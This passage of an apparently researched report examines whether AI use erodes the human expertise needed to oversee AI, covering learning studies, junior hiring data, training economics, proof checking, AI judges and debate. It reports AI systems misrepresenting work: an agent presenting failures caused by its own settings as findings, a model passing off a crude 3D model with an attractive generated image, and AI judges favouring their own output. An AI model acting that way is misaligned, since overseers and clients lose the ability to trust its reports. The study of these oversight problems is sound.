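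AI can also make people practise more of the right thing. Fan describes a trial in which 968 people practised responding to others with empathy while an AI evaluated and guided them. They improved by almost a standard deviation on most measures.

### What learners believe about their own learning

People who learn less with AI do not always realise it. The Turkish pupils with the open chatbot did worse in the exam but did not think they had learned less, and those with the tutor wrongly thought they had done better than pupils without AI. Lira and colleagues found the opposite error. People who had learned more with AI rated their learning about the same as everyone else did. Some of the software engineers judged themselves more accurately. Engineers with AI reported learning less than those without it, and one admitted to feeling "lazy".

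Surveys of workers are therefore weak evidence of lost skill. In one well-known survey, researchers from Microsoft and Carnegie Mellon University asked 319 people who use generative AI at work about their critical thinking. According to Shen and Tamkin, the workers reported putting less mental effort into tasks they did with AI. They may well be right about their effort, but the researchers didn't test what they could do without AI, and the writing experiments show that people can make less effort and still learn more. The survey is better evidence that the conditions for never-skilling exist in offices than that never-skilling is happening there.

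### From a one-hour trial to a career

A quiz taken minutes after a task is weak evidence of what someone will know in ten years. Engineers who learned Trio without AI might have forgotten most of it within a month, and those who used AI might catch up the first time they needed it at work. The quiz could also understate the harm, because learning that feels harder at the time often lasts longer. Fan reports one trial with a longer delay, in which 120 students took a surprise test after 45 days. Those who had studied with an unrestricted chatbot scored 11 percentage points below those who had studied in the traditional way.

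Small losses in learning might add up over a career, or extra practice might offset them. If the quiz scores fairly measure how much the engineers learned from each task, those with AI learned about three quarters as much as the others and would need to do a third more tasks to learn the same amount. An engineer who could finish a third more tasks in the same time with AI would lose nothing, as long as they spent the saved time on more tasks of the same kind. In the trial, though, even the four people who handed all the work to AI saved only a few minutes, and they averaged 39% on the quiz. This calculation also ignores the possibility that people who learn one library badly may find the next one harder.

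The trial's setting also differed from a job. Participants had no reason to care about Trio afterwards, and they worked with a chat assistant based on GPT-4o, a model from 2024. Shen and Tamkin expect coding agents to harm learning more because they require even less from the user. That is plausible, but the trial did not test it. Employers who want newcomers to learn without AI may also find this hard to enforce. In Shen and Tamkin's first pilot, 35% of the people who were supposed to work without AI used it anyway, and about a quarter did in the second, after stricter warnings.

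Records from online learning cover longer periods and far more people than experiments do, but they are not experimental evidence. *Faster Completion, Less Learning*, a June 2026 working paper that FutureEd describes, studied mathematics students on a learning platform. Fan reports that it drew on 3.2 million interactions and found that, once ChatGPT was available, students spent less time on problems that AI could easily solve. Their results fell on later supervised tests and rose on unsupervised ones. Students copying answers from AI would explain both changes, while worse teaching or the effects of the pandemic could explain the fall but not easily the rise.

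*When the Scaffold Stays On* (2026) comes closer to comparing generations. It found that newer competitive programmers, who solve coding puzzles against the clock, practise differently from earlier cohorts, in a way consistent with learning with AI. The difference did not come from established programmers changing their habits, and lower skill among the newcomers alone does not explain it. But the study does not establish that AI caused the difference, and the newer way of practising is not necessarily worse.

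Fan concludes that the evidence does not support a claim in either direction about whole populations. The trials that measure learning are small and short, and the companies that hold records of millions of conversations do not know what their users can do without AI. Researchers still lack a comparison of people at the same career stage who trained with and without AI. That comparison would also have to count people who never got a junior job where they could learn.

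## Whether professions still train enough new experts

Most experts develop their judgement in junior jobs, so a profession that hires fewer juniors now will probably have fewer experts later, even if each one learns as much as before. The size and timing of the decline can be partly calculated.

### A profession of 10,000

This year's experts are last year's experts, minus those who left, plus the newcomers who became competent. If *E* is the number of experts, *s* the share who leave each year and *n* the number of newcomers who reach competence, then

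E(next year) = (1 − s) × E(this year) + n

Suppose a profession has 10,000 experts, loses 3% of them a year and gains 300 newcomers. Its size stays the same. If only 150 newcomers a year now reach competence, it shrinks towards 5,000, the size at which 3% is 150 people. After *t* years it has

E(t) = 5,000 + 5,000 × 0.97^t

Two other assumptions in the table are that each expert starts out reviewing 100 pieces of AI work a year and that the total volume needing review grows by 5% a year. All the inputs are illustrative and do not describe any real profession.

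| Years after the inflow halves | Experts | Reviews per expert | Reviews per expert if the inflow had stayed at 300 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10,000 | 100 | 100 |
| 10 | 8,700 | 188 | 163 |
| 20 | 7,700 | 344 | 265 |
| 30 | 7,000 | 617 | 432 |

The profession shrinks by only 1.5% in the first year and takes about 23 years to reach half of its eventual loss. After ten years, it is only 13% smaller, but the whole loss is among experts who qualified within the past decade, whose number has halved from about 2,600 to 1,300. The average expert is then more experienced than before, so the profession's work might even improve for a while.

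Training time delays the loss further. If a beginner needs ten years to become competent, halving the number of beginners today has no effect on the number of experts for ten years, and the profession does not fall to 8,700 until year 20. If it then went back to 300 newcomers a year, it would need another 23 years to regain half its losses. It could recover faster by training more people than before, or by persuading older experts to retire later.

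In this example, the growing volume of work adds more to each expert's load than the falling number of experts does. Each expert has 88% more to review after ten years, and would have had 63% more even if the profession had kept its size. Unless AI-assisted oversight reduces that load, people are likely to review less carefully. *Innovating with Generative AI* (De Freitas, Israeli and colleagues, 2026) describes this problem in companies that screen ideas for new products, where AI greatly increases the number of ideas and overloaded evaluators fall back on shortcuts that count against unusual ideas.

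### Young workers in jobs exposed to AI

The most detailed evidence on the inflow comes from American payroll records. *Canaries in the Coal Mine?* (Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen, 2026) uses data from the payroll company ADP. It was first published in August 2025 and revised a year later. The main sample covers firms that appear in the data every month from January 2021 to June 2026 and together employ 3.5 to 5 million people. The researchers ranked occupations by how far language models could take over or speed up their tasks, then divided them into five groups.

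Between November 2022, when ChatGPT came out, and June 2026, employment of people aged 22 to 25 fell by about 11% in the two groups of occupations most exposed to AI and grew by about 10% in the other three. Young people's employment in the exposed jobs is therefore about 19% lower than if it had grown as fast as in the other jobs (0.89 ÷ 1.10 = 0.81). Experienced workers show no comparable gap, and total employment in the most exposed group grew by about 4%.

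The gap is widening, though more slowly than the headline figures in successive versions of the paper suggest. Earlier versions reported declines of 13% and 16% using a different method, which adjusted for shocks to individual firms. By the current method, the shortfall was 15% in July 2025.

Young people's employment has fallen mostly because employers hired fewer of them, not because they dismissed more. Young workers in the jobs most exposed to AI became less likely to leave or lose those jobs, and the drop was at least as large as in the least exposed jobs. Employment also fell most in jobs where people use Claude mainly to automate tasks, while young people's employment did not show the same decline where people use it mainly to assist their own work.

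Government records also support this. *You’re (not) Hired* (2026), a US Census Bureau working paper, found that employment of people aged 22 to 24 fell by 12% in the industries most exposed to AI over the ten quarters after ChatGPT's release, mainly because firms hired fewer of them. The hiring rate had largely recovered by early 2025, but it is measured as a share of current employment, so the same rate in a smaller workforce means fewer hires than before.

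Hosseini Maasoum and Lichtinger found that junior employment fell relative to senior employment at firms that adopted AI, again mostly through slower hiring, according to *Generative AI and the Reorganization of Labor Demand* (2026). In France, Bergeaud, Bertheau and colleagues report in *Generative AI*, an October 2026 article for the Banque de France, that permanent hires of young people fell more in occupations exposed to AI. They also report that fewer contracts ended, and that total employment did not differ significantly between firms that use AI intensively and other firms.

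In Denmark, by contrast, *Still Waters, Rapid Currents* (Humlum and Vestergaard, 2026) linked surveys of chatbot use to official employment records and found no effect on earnings or hours. It ruled out effects larger than 2% two years after ChatGPT's launch. Another version of the study, *Large Language Models Small Labor Market Effects*, reports the same for early-career jobs. However, the study covers a period before AI agents were widely used.

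### AI, interest rates or earlier over-hiring

In *Looking for the Ladder*, two Google economists, Iscenko and Curto Millet, blame interest rates instead. The US central bank began raising rates sharply in March 2022. Vacancies in the occupations most exposed to AI peaked that March and April, more than six months before ChatGPT was released. Almost half of the fall in young people's employment in software engineering and customer service had happened by June 2023, when few companies could have reorganised their work around a chatbot. Vacancies for junior and senior posts also fell roughly in parallel.

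They add that a general hiring freeze can look like a loss of junior jobs. In an occupation with equal numbers of workers of every age from 22 to 65, a year without hiring or dismissals would shrink the group aged 22 to 25 by a quarter, because the 25-year-olds turn 26 and no new 22-year-olds join. Older groups would stay the same size because younger colleagues age into them.

This is a good objection to blaming AI, but it does little to ease concern about the supply of experts, because the occupation in the example has lost a whole year of newcomers whatever stopped the hiring. The cause mainly affects how long the loss lasts. If high interest rates were responsible, hiring should recover when they fall, but employers who no longer need juniors would have no reason to resume hiring them.

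Interest rates now look like at most a partial explanation for the disproportionate fall in entry-level hiring. Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen (2026) argue in a reply, *Canaries, Interest Rates, and Timing*, that rates do not explain it. The August revision of their payroll study shows the gap still widening after rates had stabilised and begun to fall. Adjusting for each occupation's sensitivity to interest rates hardly changes the result, though the sensitivity measure predates 2020 and may suit factories better than offices. *You're (not) Hired* estimates that rate changes could account for up to a quarter of young workers' relative decline.

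Over-hiring during the pandemic also explains part of the fall. Young people's employment in the most exposed jobs rose sharply in 2020 relative to the least exposed jobs, then fell about 30 percentage points from its peak. Roughly 13 of those points reversed the earlier rise, and the other 17 took relative employment below where it was before the rise. Excluding technology firms or computer occupations makes little difference, so the decline is not confined to software companies that over-hired.

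Two other checks weaken the payroll result more. Exposed jobs tend to employ graduates, and adjusting for this cuts the gap between the most and least exposed groups from 18 percentage points to 9. Brynjolfsson and colleagues point out that the adjustment might remove part of AI's own effect, since language models are good at the kind of knowledge that universities teach. It might also remove the effect of something else that hurt graduates, such as disrupted education during the pandemic. A national survey also shows a much smaller gap for 2022 to 2024, of 2.2 points, which could be chance, compared with 13.2 in the payroll data.

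Young workers have had similar setbacks before. Meng and Chen (2026), in *Young Workers in Jobs Exposed to Generative Artificial Intelligence*, compared young and older workers in industries exposed to generative AI and in other industries. By their measure, young people's relative employment in exposed industries recently fell by about 16%. It fell by about 15% during and after the 2001 recession, and by about 18% during and after the 2008–09 recession. Older workers in the same industries also fared worse in those earlier periods, but they have not clearly done so this time. Meng and Chen conclude that young people probably have less access to these jobs, but that they cannot tell from the data whether AI is the reason.

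AI is probably one of several causes of young Americans' worsening position in the job market. The St. Louis Fed's *How Shifts in Labor Supply and Demand Shape Outcomes for Young Workers* (2026) attributes the largest share of the decline between April 2023 and December 2025 to a fall in job openings of all kinds, and a smaller but meaningful share to demand for AI-related jobs, particularly among new graduates.

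### From junior jobs to experts

None of these studies suggests that the inflow of new experts has halved across the professions. If the profession of 10,000 lost 19% of its newcomers instead of half, it would have about 9,500 experts after ten years and 8,900 after thirty. A shortfall of that size would be manageable if neither it nor the amount of work grew.

A fall in hiring of young people for jobs exposed to AI is only a rough guide to the fall in new experts, because many young people in these jobs are not on the way to becoming experts. Exposed workers include receptionists and customer-service staff as well as programmers. Firms may also hire fewer juniors but choose better ones, in which case the number who become experts would fall by less than the number hired.

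The number of new experts could also fall by more than hiring does, because it equals the number of juniors hired multiplied by the share who reach competence. If firms hire 20% fewer juniors and never-skilling also cuts that share by 20%, the number of new experts falls by 36%. Employment data would show only the drop in hiring. More university graduates would not make up for either drop unless someone hired and trained them.

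Total employment is a poor guide to whether professions still train new experts. FAI's *The Bottom Rung*, an article from an American think tank, reports that local industries with greater exposure to AI gained both output and jobs. But a growing industry can fill its new jobs with experienced people and train nobody.

### Who pays for training

A firm that trains a junior bears the cost, but the junior can take the skill to a competitor. The economist Gary Becker argued that firms will therefore not pay to teach general skills, those useful to many employers. In Silicon Continent's *The AI Becker problem*, Luis Garicano, an economist at the London School of Economics, explains that professions have solved this by having juniors accept low pay and do routine work that earns the firm money while they learn. A law firm, for example, can bill clients $400 to $600 an hour for a first-year lawyer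 to review contracts. AI can now do much of that work.

Suppose, with invented numbers, that training a junior for two years costs a law firm $200,000 in pay and senior lawyers' time, and that the junior's work is worth $170,000, leaving the firm with a loss of $30,000. If the firm can then pay the trained lawyer $15,000 a year less than their work is worth, it recovers the loss in two years. Once AI does half of the junior's work, what remains is worth only $85,000. The loss grows to $115,000 and takes nearly eight years to recover, and a rival that trains nobody can hire the lawyer long before then.

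Economists have focused on whether firms can underpay trained staff in this way. Acemoglu and Pischke (1999), in *Beyond Becker*, agree that firms in a perfectly competitive labour market would never pay for general training, since trained workers could earn the full value of their skills elsewhere. Real labour markets are less competitive, and the evidence surveyed in the paper fits theories in which firms do pay. One reason, which they develop in *Why Do Firms Train?*, is that an employer knows better than its rivals how good its staff are, so rivals offer less and the employer keeps part of the gain from training.

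Their model has two stable outcomes. In one, workers often quit and firms train little; in the other, workers stay and firms train more. *The Structure of Wages and Investment in General Training* adds that minimum wages and union agreements can encourage training by narrowing the pay gap between skilled and unskilled workers. It suggests firms in Europe and Japan may therefore provide more general training than American ones. The incentive problem is real but varies between countries, and Becker's argument alone does not show that training will collapse. European labour markets do not guarantee training either, as the fall in permanent hires of young people in France suggests.

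AI may also make trained people more valuable. If the law firm could keep $40,000 a year from the work of a lawyer who uses AI well, it would recover its $115,000 in under three years. *Training in the Age of AI* (Garicano and Rayo, 2025) compares the output of a fully trained person with that of a novice who knows just enough to outperform AI. If the ratio is above *e*, about 2.72, training is at least as profitable as it was before AI. For example, if the trained lawyer produces $300 of work an hour and the novice $100, the ratio is 3, which is above the threshold. If AI improves until a novice must produce $150 an hour to outperform it, while the trained lawyer still produces $300, the ratio falls to 2. Firms then have less to gain from training, and further progress in AI could end it altogether.

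In Kellogg Insight's *Are Apprentices an Endangered Species?* (2026), Rayo warns that "the currency that apprentices are using to buy knowledge is vanishing." The model improves on simpler warnings by allowing for the opposite outcome. A company could find out which outcome applies by tracking how much its best-trained people produce with AI and how much AI produces alone.

Ide (2025), in *Automation, AI, and the Intergenerational Transmission of Knowledge*, models how automating entry-level work affects a whole economy. Beginners learn by working beside experts, but they cannot afford to pay for the experience, so firms automate more entry-level work than would be best for society. Ide estimates that automating 5% of this work would lower annual growth in US output per person by about 0.05 percentage points, and automating 30% would lower it by about 0.35. These figures are rough illustrations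 that leave out AI's contribution to new ideas and assume that all entry-level tasks teach something, which is doubtful for tasks like photocopying. A result more useful for oversight is that if junior jobs disappeared for twenty years and then came back, growth would recover, but the economy would permanently have less practical knowledge.

No firm in these models accounts for the loss of oversight when fewer experts are trained. An expert who catches a dangerous error protects patients, clients and other users of the same AI system, but the firm that trained the expert is not paid for most of this benefit. In an opinion article for VentureBeat, Ahmad Al-Dahle, Airbnb's chief technology officer, argues that fields could lose the people who check AI through "a thousand individually rational economic decisions". He reports that large technology companies hire half as many new graduates as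 in 2019. That matches the halved inflow in the example, but the comparison starts three years before ChatGPT and covers only one group of employers. If training benefits people who do not pay for it, there is a case for protecting or subsidising training posts.

### What nobody counts

No data series records how many people can evaluate AI work in a given field. Payroll and census records count people by age and occupation, so they don't distinguish a 24-year-old programmer who understands the code from one who only approves it. Professional registers list licence holders, but someone with a licence may not be able to find an AI system's mistakes unaided.

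Researchers also lack good data on how people get from a first job to competence. Meng and Chen have no data on first jobs, training or later careers, so they can't tell whether young people are failing to enter a profession or leaving soon after they do. Iscenko and Curto Millet call data on how tasks are changing at each level of seniority a "critical missing piece". Without such data, a loss of training could go unnoticed, because an employer could still report 50 trainees after AI had taken over the work that used to train them.

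A profession would need four numbers each year to fill in the equation: how many beginners start, how many of them pass a test of unaided skill, how many experts leave, and how much AI work needs review. It would get the earliest warning from the first two, because the total number of experts could look healthy for a decade or more after the inflow of new experts had fallen.

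## Whether checking AI work requires being able to do it

A profession with fewer or less practised experts could still oversee AI if checking work took much less skill than doing it. Checking does take much less skill in some fields, but in others a reviewer has to repeat much of the work or predict how it will turn out.

### Finding an answer and checking one

A person looking for two whole numbers larger than 1 that multiply to 8,633 could divide it by each prime number in turn, starting with 2, and would succeed on the 24th attempt, with 89. If an AI system gives them the answer 89 × 97, they can check it with one multiplication, without needing to trust the system or know how it found the numbers.

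Checking is no longer easier than doing the work when the system says that no answer exists. If it correctly says that 8,641 has no factors besides 1 and itself, a person checking this by division would have to try all 24 primes below its square root. Professional work includes many claims that something is absent, such as that a head scan shows no bleed or that a contract is missing no clause. A reviewer can confirm them only by searching again.

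Other work is hard to check because the result comes late. A research plan can look sensible but propose experiments that could never settle the question, and the team may discover this only after a year's work. A doctor who decides to leave a small growth alone may not learn for five years whether that was right. Someone who must approve such decisions before the results are known has to predict the outcome, which takes much the same knowledge as making the decisions.

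A hospital can test an AI system's diagnoses on stored scans from patients whose later history it knows, and a few specialists could run that test for a whole country. But the test only measures how often the system is right, so it can't show whether the system is right about today's patient. A new research plan may have no comparable old cases to test against.

*Intelligent AI Delegation* treats how easily work can be checked as one factor that should determine how people delegate it to AI. Mathematical proofs and formally verified code allow "trustless" delegation because a computer can check the result. Open-ended research needs either a system that people have good reason to trust or expensive human oversight.

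### What a proof checker leaves to people

Formal mathematics is the closest match to the multiplication example. A person or an AI system writes a proof in a language such as Lean, and a program checks that every step follows from the earlier ones by fixed rules.

In November 2026 the startup Physical Superintelligence (PSI) announced a proof of the Aaronson-Ambainis conjecture, which had been open since 2008. According to PSI's *A proof of the Aaronson-Ambainis conjecture* (2026), its research system, running a non-public Anthropic model, had a complete proof on the third day. The system later improved the result twice, and the final version also passed Lean's check.

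The conjecture concerns yes-or-no questions about random strings of 0s and 1s, and whether a quantum computer can answer them after reading exponentially fewer digits than an ordinary computer. Its authors reduced this to a problem about polynomials, which PSI explains with a dial wired to on-off switches. The dial always shows a number between 0 and 1. Each group of at most *d* switches adds or subtracts a fixed amount when all the switches in it are on. The influence of a switch is the amount by which flipping it moves the dial, squared and averaged over all settings. In PSI's example with four switches, one has an influence of 0.25 and the others have 0.02 or less. If *v* is the variance of the dial's reading, the theorem says that for some fixed power *k*

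largest influence ≥ (v / d)^k

however many switches there are.

The hard part is "however many switches there are". If the limit could shrink as switches were added, the statement would be far easier to prove, and mathematicians already knew that version. If someone wrote the easier version in Lean by mistake, a correct proof of it would pass, because the program checks the proof only against the statement in the file. People therefore still have to read the formal statement and every definition it uses, and judge whether it matches the intended claim. That takes knowledge of the field, but much less than finding the proof does.

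Scott Aaronson, the computer scientist who posed the Aaronson-Ambainis conjecture with Andris Ambainis, had not yet understood the AI's proof when he wrote about it. In *Aaronson-Ambainis Conjecture proved! (By AI, of course)*, Aaronson (2026) says he believes the proof anyway because it has a Lean certificate and because human experts had gone through it and understood it. "I'm no longer an expert on my own conjecture!" he adds. The experts who wrote an explanation of the proof had proved a special case of the conjecture that August, so understanding it took people already working on the problem.

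Mathematicians now often have a certificate that a proof is correct long before they understand the proof. OpenAI released 372 results in October 2026, and Aaronson wrote in *The Mathocalypse* (2026) that some had Lean certificates but that people seemed to have understood almost none of the proofs. The proof of the Riemann hypothesis that he describes in *The stochastic parrots have apparently proved the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) runs to 17.4 million lines of Lean. Reading it at 1,000 lines an hour, 2,000 hours a year, would take almost nine years, but nobody has to read it to know that the theorem is true.

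Lean can check a theorem's proof, but it can't prevent people from misreading what the theorem means. After PSI's announcement, a computer science professor told 137,000 followers that "the dream of quantum supremacy is dead", meaning the hope that quantum computers will far outperform ordinary ones. Aaronson replied that the theorem rules out one kind of advantage, which he and Ambainis had never expected to exist, and has no effect on the best-known quantum algorithms.

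Programmers can use proof checkers too, if someone first writes down exactly what a program should do, which is harder than it sounds. A programmer who wants a list sorted might require only that the output be in order. A program that deletes the list would meet that requirement, since an empty list is never out of order. The programmer must also require that the output contain the same items as the input. Nobody knows how to write the full requirement for a booking website that customers find easy to use.

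A benchmark, or standard test, can replace the reviewer in some research. In *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-Characterized Alignment Failures*, Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026) had AI agents look for ways to train AI models out of ten known faults, such as flattering the user. The agents' best methods did better than those of 28 experienced researchers who had up to eight hours each. Public benchmarks measured how well the methods worked, so comparing them didn't require being a better researcher than the agents. But someone still had to judge whether a good score meant the fault was gone, so Chen and colleagues also tried the best methods on a benchmark the agents had not trained against, and in longer test conversations.

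### Epoch AI's own work

Many jobs have neither a formal statement nor a trustworthy score. Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI progress, tested models on tasks from its own work, such as planning research, designing graphics and drafting short articles. Its staff graded the results by hand against the standard they expect of employees.

In the first round, in October 2026, the best models met 65% of that standard on average. The second round, in November, used newer models. *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026) reports that none of the six met the employee standard on any task. OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra averaged 65%, 17 points below Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2.

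*We tried to automate Epoch* (Hong, Burnham and Bye, 2026) describes a pilot experiment from the October round in which GPT-6 Astra had to test other models. Astra set the limit on the models' output too low, so 22% of the runs ended without an answer. It then presented those failures as an important finding about the models' abilities. A reader of the finished report would see a clear numerical result. To catch the error, they would have to suspect that the models had reached the limit before answering, and then check the settings. People who have run such experiments know to check this, often because they have made the same mistake.

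Mitchell and colleagues argue that reviewing finished output misses errors, because AI systems go wrong at rates and in patterns that such reviews don't pick up. They also note that experts rely on AI too much just outside their own field, as an experienced software developer may when an agent writes code in an unfamiliar language.

Epoch's test is small, with 11 tasks in the October round (Mantell and Stewart 2026, *The Epoch Brief*), and the graders judged work against their own habits. Models may have lost some points for not matching Epoch's house style, as when Fable 5.1 made a chart that Epoch's staff found cluttered. Models also did better on clearly defined tasks, and Epoch dropped a simple charting task because Fable 5.1 usually got it right on the first try.

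### AI systems as judges

If people can't review all this work, AI systems might. Epoch's November results are evidence against relying on them entirely, because Hong found that the models preferred their own output to better work by people. A company that let a model choose between its own draft and an employee's would sometimes discard the better draft and record the AI's as the winner.

Tech Times' *When AI Grades AI* (2026), a news report, describes a study of 20 models by Jinming Yang and colleagues in which more capable models were no less biased towards their own work, and could be more so. But the bias may depend on the task. Garg's *Does a model's character affect how it judges other models?* (2026) reports a November 2026 experiment in which AI judges only slightly favoured short stories from their own model family. Using a judge from another developer would be a precaution against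 this bias, but it would not help with errors that all current models tend to overlook.

A larger comparison shows how inaccurate an AI judge can be even when self-preference is not the main problem. The Remote Labor Index gives AI agents real freelance projects in fields such as architecture, animation and data analysis, and human graders decide whether a client would accept the result. Its developers built an AI judge and adjusted it until it matched the human graders on earlier models. The Center for AI Safety's *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation* reports that they then tried the judge on two newer models.

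| Model | Accepted by human graders | Accepted by the AI judge |
|---|---|---|
| Earlier models, used to adjust the judge | 3.3% | about 3% |
| GPT-5.5 | 6.25% | 17.9% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 8.33% | 18.8% |

Human graders rejected at least about two thirds of the GPT-5.5 projects that the judge accepted. The judge had seemed accurate on the older models, and the problem appeared only when people graded the new model's work. A company that checked its AI judge once and then upgraded its AI workers would have missed it.

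The Center for AI Safety suggests that the judge failed because checking these projects takes the same skills as doing them. In one project, the client wanted a 3D model of a bathroom and realistic pictures of it. GPT-5.5 delivered a crude model and used an image generator to make an attractive picture instead. A checker can't tell this from the picture alone and has to open the model in the right software and inspect its shape. Current AI agents are weak at operating such software.

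The judge did rank the models in nearly the right order (a rank correlation of 0.90), so it was useful for comparing them. The work also improved when a separate AI critic reviewed each project and the worker agent revised it in response. AI reviewers can therefore be useful even where they cannot be trusted to judge whether work is good enough.

### People judging with AI help

AI could also help less expert people judge AI work. In debate, a method that Irving and colleagues proposed in 2018, two AI systems argue for opposite answers and a person decides between them. Debate is meant to help people recognise flaws they could never have found themselves, by having the opposing AI point them out. Researchers usually compare it with "consultancy", in which a single AI argues for one answer, which is wrong half the time.

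In an influential early test of debate, Khan and colleagues (2024) let the debaters read a text that the judge could not. Debates between stronger models helped weaker judges more. Stronger single advisers made judges less accurate, because judges agreed with them more often whether they were right or wrong. The debaters could quote the hidden text as evidence, but an overseer often has all the information and lacks the knowledge to interpret it. In experiments without a hidden text, Kenton and colleagues (2024) found that judges were not consistently more accurate with a debate than when they answered alone.

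Three newer studies tested people on subjects they knew little about or disagreed on. *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims* (2025) asked people with mainstream or sceptical views on COVID-19 to judge factual claims about it. *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (Carro, Mester and colleagues, 2026) used ten little-known scientific and technological developments, with Claude Opus 4.5 arguing both sides. *Confirmation bias* (Recchia, Mangat and colleagues, 2025) gave 192 people questions on law, medicine and the grammar of Lojban, an invented language, and let them question a 2023 OpenAI model that was right three times out of four.

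| Study | Help | Correct before | Correct after |
|---|---|---|---|
| *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims* | Debate | 63.2% | 70.1% |
| | Single adviser | 61.4% | 60.0% |
| Carro and colleagues | Debate | 41.3% | 57.6% |
| | Single adviser | 51.3% | 48.8% |
| | Debate, several judges with weighted votes | 45.8% | 65.3% |
| Recchia and colleagues | Conversation with the AI | 55% | 71% |

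Debate beat the single adviser in both studies that compared them, but the 16-point gain in Carro's study is less impressive than it looks. Each question had two possible answers, and by design about half of the judges started with a false belief about the subject. If the debate had only confused everyone into guessing, accuracy would still have risen from 41.3% to about 50%. With roughly 100 judgements per experiment, the final score of 57.6% is not clearly better than guessing. Carro and colleagues also say that the benefit carried over to related questions, but that rise, from 50.6% to 58.4%, could easily be due to chance.

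The people in Recchia's study improved by about as much, but mostly by deferring to the AI. The AI alone scored 75%, so they would have done better by copying all its answers. The published figures imply that they were right about 82% of the time when the AI was right but only 38% of the time when it was wrong, which is when an overseer is needed.

In 72 conversations, participants reached the right answer despite the AI's error. In 40 of these, they got the AI to contradict itself, pieced the answer together from several questions, or both. In another 20, the AI gave the right answer this time. Half the participants first read AI-written arguments for both answers. They did better than the others when the AI was wrong, but not overall, probably because they also gave its correct answers less weight.

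Checking the AI's answers online did not reliably protect people from errors either. In a second experiment, Recchia and colleagues let participants research long answers from GPT-4, and the participants became more confident in the answers, even wrong ones.

Recchia and colleagues also re-examined a 2022 experiment by Bowman and colleagues, in which people working with an AI had outperformed both the AI alone and people alone. They found that the participants had probably benefited from knowing things the model did not, because they could answer the questions they knew and defer to the model on the rest. That strategy works only while people know things the model doesn't, so it becomes less effective as people learn less or models learn more.

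This kind of help may also become less effective as AI improves. *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (2026) summarises results from Engels and colleagues (2025), who measured oversight in four games, using chess-style ratings to express how much stronger one side was. Debate had the highest success rate for a given gap in strength, but every method did worse as the overseen system got stronger. A loss of human skill would also widen the gap, although AI progress may widen it much faster.

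People did better where they could compare each suggestion with a document. *AI Assistance for Human Review of Default Judgments* (2026) tested an assistant for reviewing court cases that a plaintiff can win because the defendant never responded. Reviewers must check each case against a list of legal requirements. With the assistant, they were faster and more accurate, and they rejected more invalid cases without rejecting many more valid ones. They sometimes relied on the assistant too much, but they caught most of its mistakes and generally did better with it than it did alone. Having a list of requirements and a case file may explain these results, since reviewers can look up whether a signature is missing but not whether an argument about contract law is sound.

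It is less clear that an AI judge could take the person's place in a debate. In Carro's study, debate raised GPT-5.2's accuracy as a judge from 85% to 90%, while Claude Sonnet 4's fell from 85% to 79%, though the drop could be due to chance.

### Few experts or many

A few experts with good tools could oversee a great deal of mathematics, and any software or research for which someone can write a precise requirement or a sound benchmark. They would write the requirement, confirm that it matches what people want, and explain what the results mean. For a formally verified proof, they would need to read only the statement carefully, whether the proof has a thousand lines or 17 million. These fields could lose many practitioners before oversight suffered, as long as those who remained were very good.

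AI judges could help a limited number of experts check more open-ended work too, if people used them to sort the work and not to approve it. An expert who looked only at the GPT-5.5 projects that the AI judge accepted would have examined 18 in every 100. Sorting this way makes sense where wrongly rejecting good work does little harm, as with a batch of logo designs. It is riskier with medical scans, because a patient whose scan the AI wrongly clears may never reach the expert.

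Broad practical skill still matters where each case depends on its own facts, an error may be an omission, and the outcome arrives too late to help. This is true of reading scans, reviewing contracts and approving research plans. Each needs many competent people because judging one case does not settle the next. Debate may help them, but the gains so far are too small to make a novice a reliable reviewer.

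Even there, a checker may not need every skill of the person who does the work. Someone who can't design a bathroom could still expose the fake bathroom picture by opening the 3D model. Recognising that an experiment failed because of its settings is more likely to require experience of running experiments, and the engineers who learned a code library with AI's help trailed the others most on questions about finding errors. None of the debate or assistance experiments compares people who have done the work for years with people who have trained only to check it. Until someone does, it will be unclear how much a profession risks by replacing practice at the work with practice at reviewing it.

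## Which training and institutional responses the evidence supports

Professions that need many competent evaluators have to keep experienced people in practice and make sure newcomers learn. Mitchell and colleagues give the fullest list of ways to do this, with more than twenty measures in six groups. Some make users think before they approve an action, and others save experts' attention for the decisions that need it. The remaining groups cover monitoring how well people review, training them, limiting their fatigue, and choosing competent people who have a reason to do the job well. Mitchell and colleagues recommend combining several measures but don't test any of them in their paper.

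The table grades these and other responses by the best evidence for each. "Tested with outcomes" means researchers measured an effect on real work or on pupils' learning. "Laboratory" means the evidence comes from experiments on artificial or small simulated tasks. "Proposed" covers everything else, including measures already in use whose effect is unclear.

| Response | Problem it addresses | Grade |
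|---|---|---|
| Regular unaided practice, including simulators | Deskilling | Tested with outcomes, but not on people who work with AI |
| Recording a judgement before seeing the AI's | Automation bias | Laboratory |
| Planted errors | Inattention | Laboratory |
| Rotation between aided and unaided work | Deskilling | Proposed |
| AI tutors that withhold answers | Never-skilling | Tested with outcomes in a school |
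| Assigning tasks to juniors for what they teach | Never-skilling | Proposed |
| Official advice to fly by hand | Deskilling | Proposed |
| Unaided licensing examinations | Deskilling and never-skilling | Proposed, though scores predict patients' survival |
| A legal duty to use competent overseers | Lack of competence or authority | Proposed |
| Paid training posts | Too few newcomers | Proposed |
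| Public bodies that employ evaluators | Too few experts | Proposed |

Nothing in the table would let people judge work that is beyond any human expert. Organisations can still restrict what an AI system may do without approval, or have software check properties that can be verified without judgement. Both measures, which are on Mitchell and colleagues' list, reduce the number of decisions people face but don't make anyone better at the rest.

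### Practice without AI

People lose a lot of skill when they stop practising. In their 1998 review of skill-decay experiments, Arthur and colleagues found almost no loss right after training, but a loss of about 1.4 standard deviations after more than a year without practice. Someone who had been average would then do worse than about 92% of people did originally. Many participants in such experiments had only just learned the task, so experienced professionals may lose less.

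How often people practise matters too. In a trial that Anderson and colleagues published in 2019, hospital staff practised resuscitation on a manikin at different intervals for a year. By the end, 58% of those who practised monthly performed it excellently, compared with 26% of those who practised every three months and 15% who practised once a year. Resuscitation is a short physical routine, so a radiologist may need a different schedule, but the result gives reason to doubt that an annual refresher is enough.

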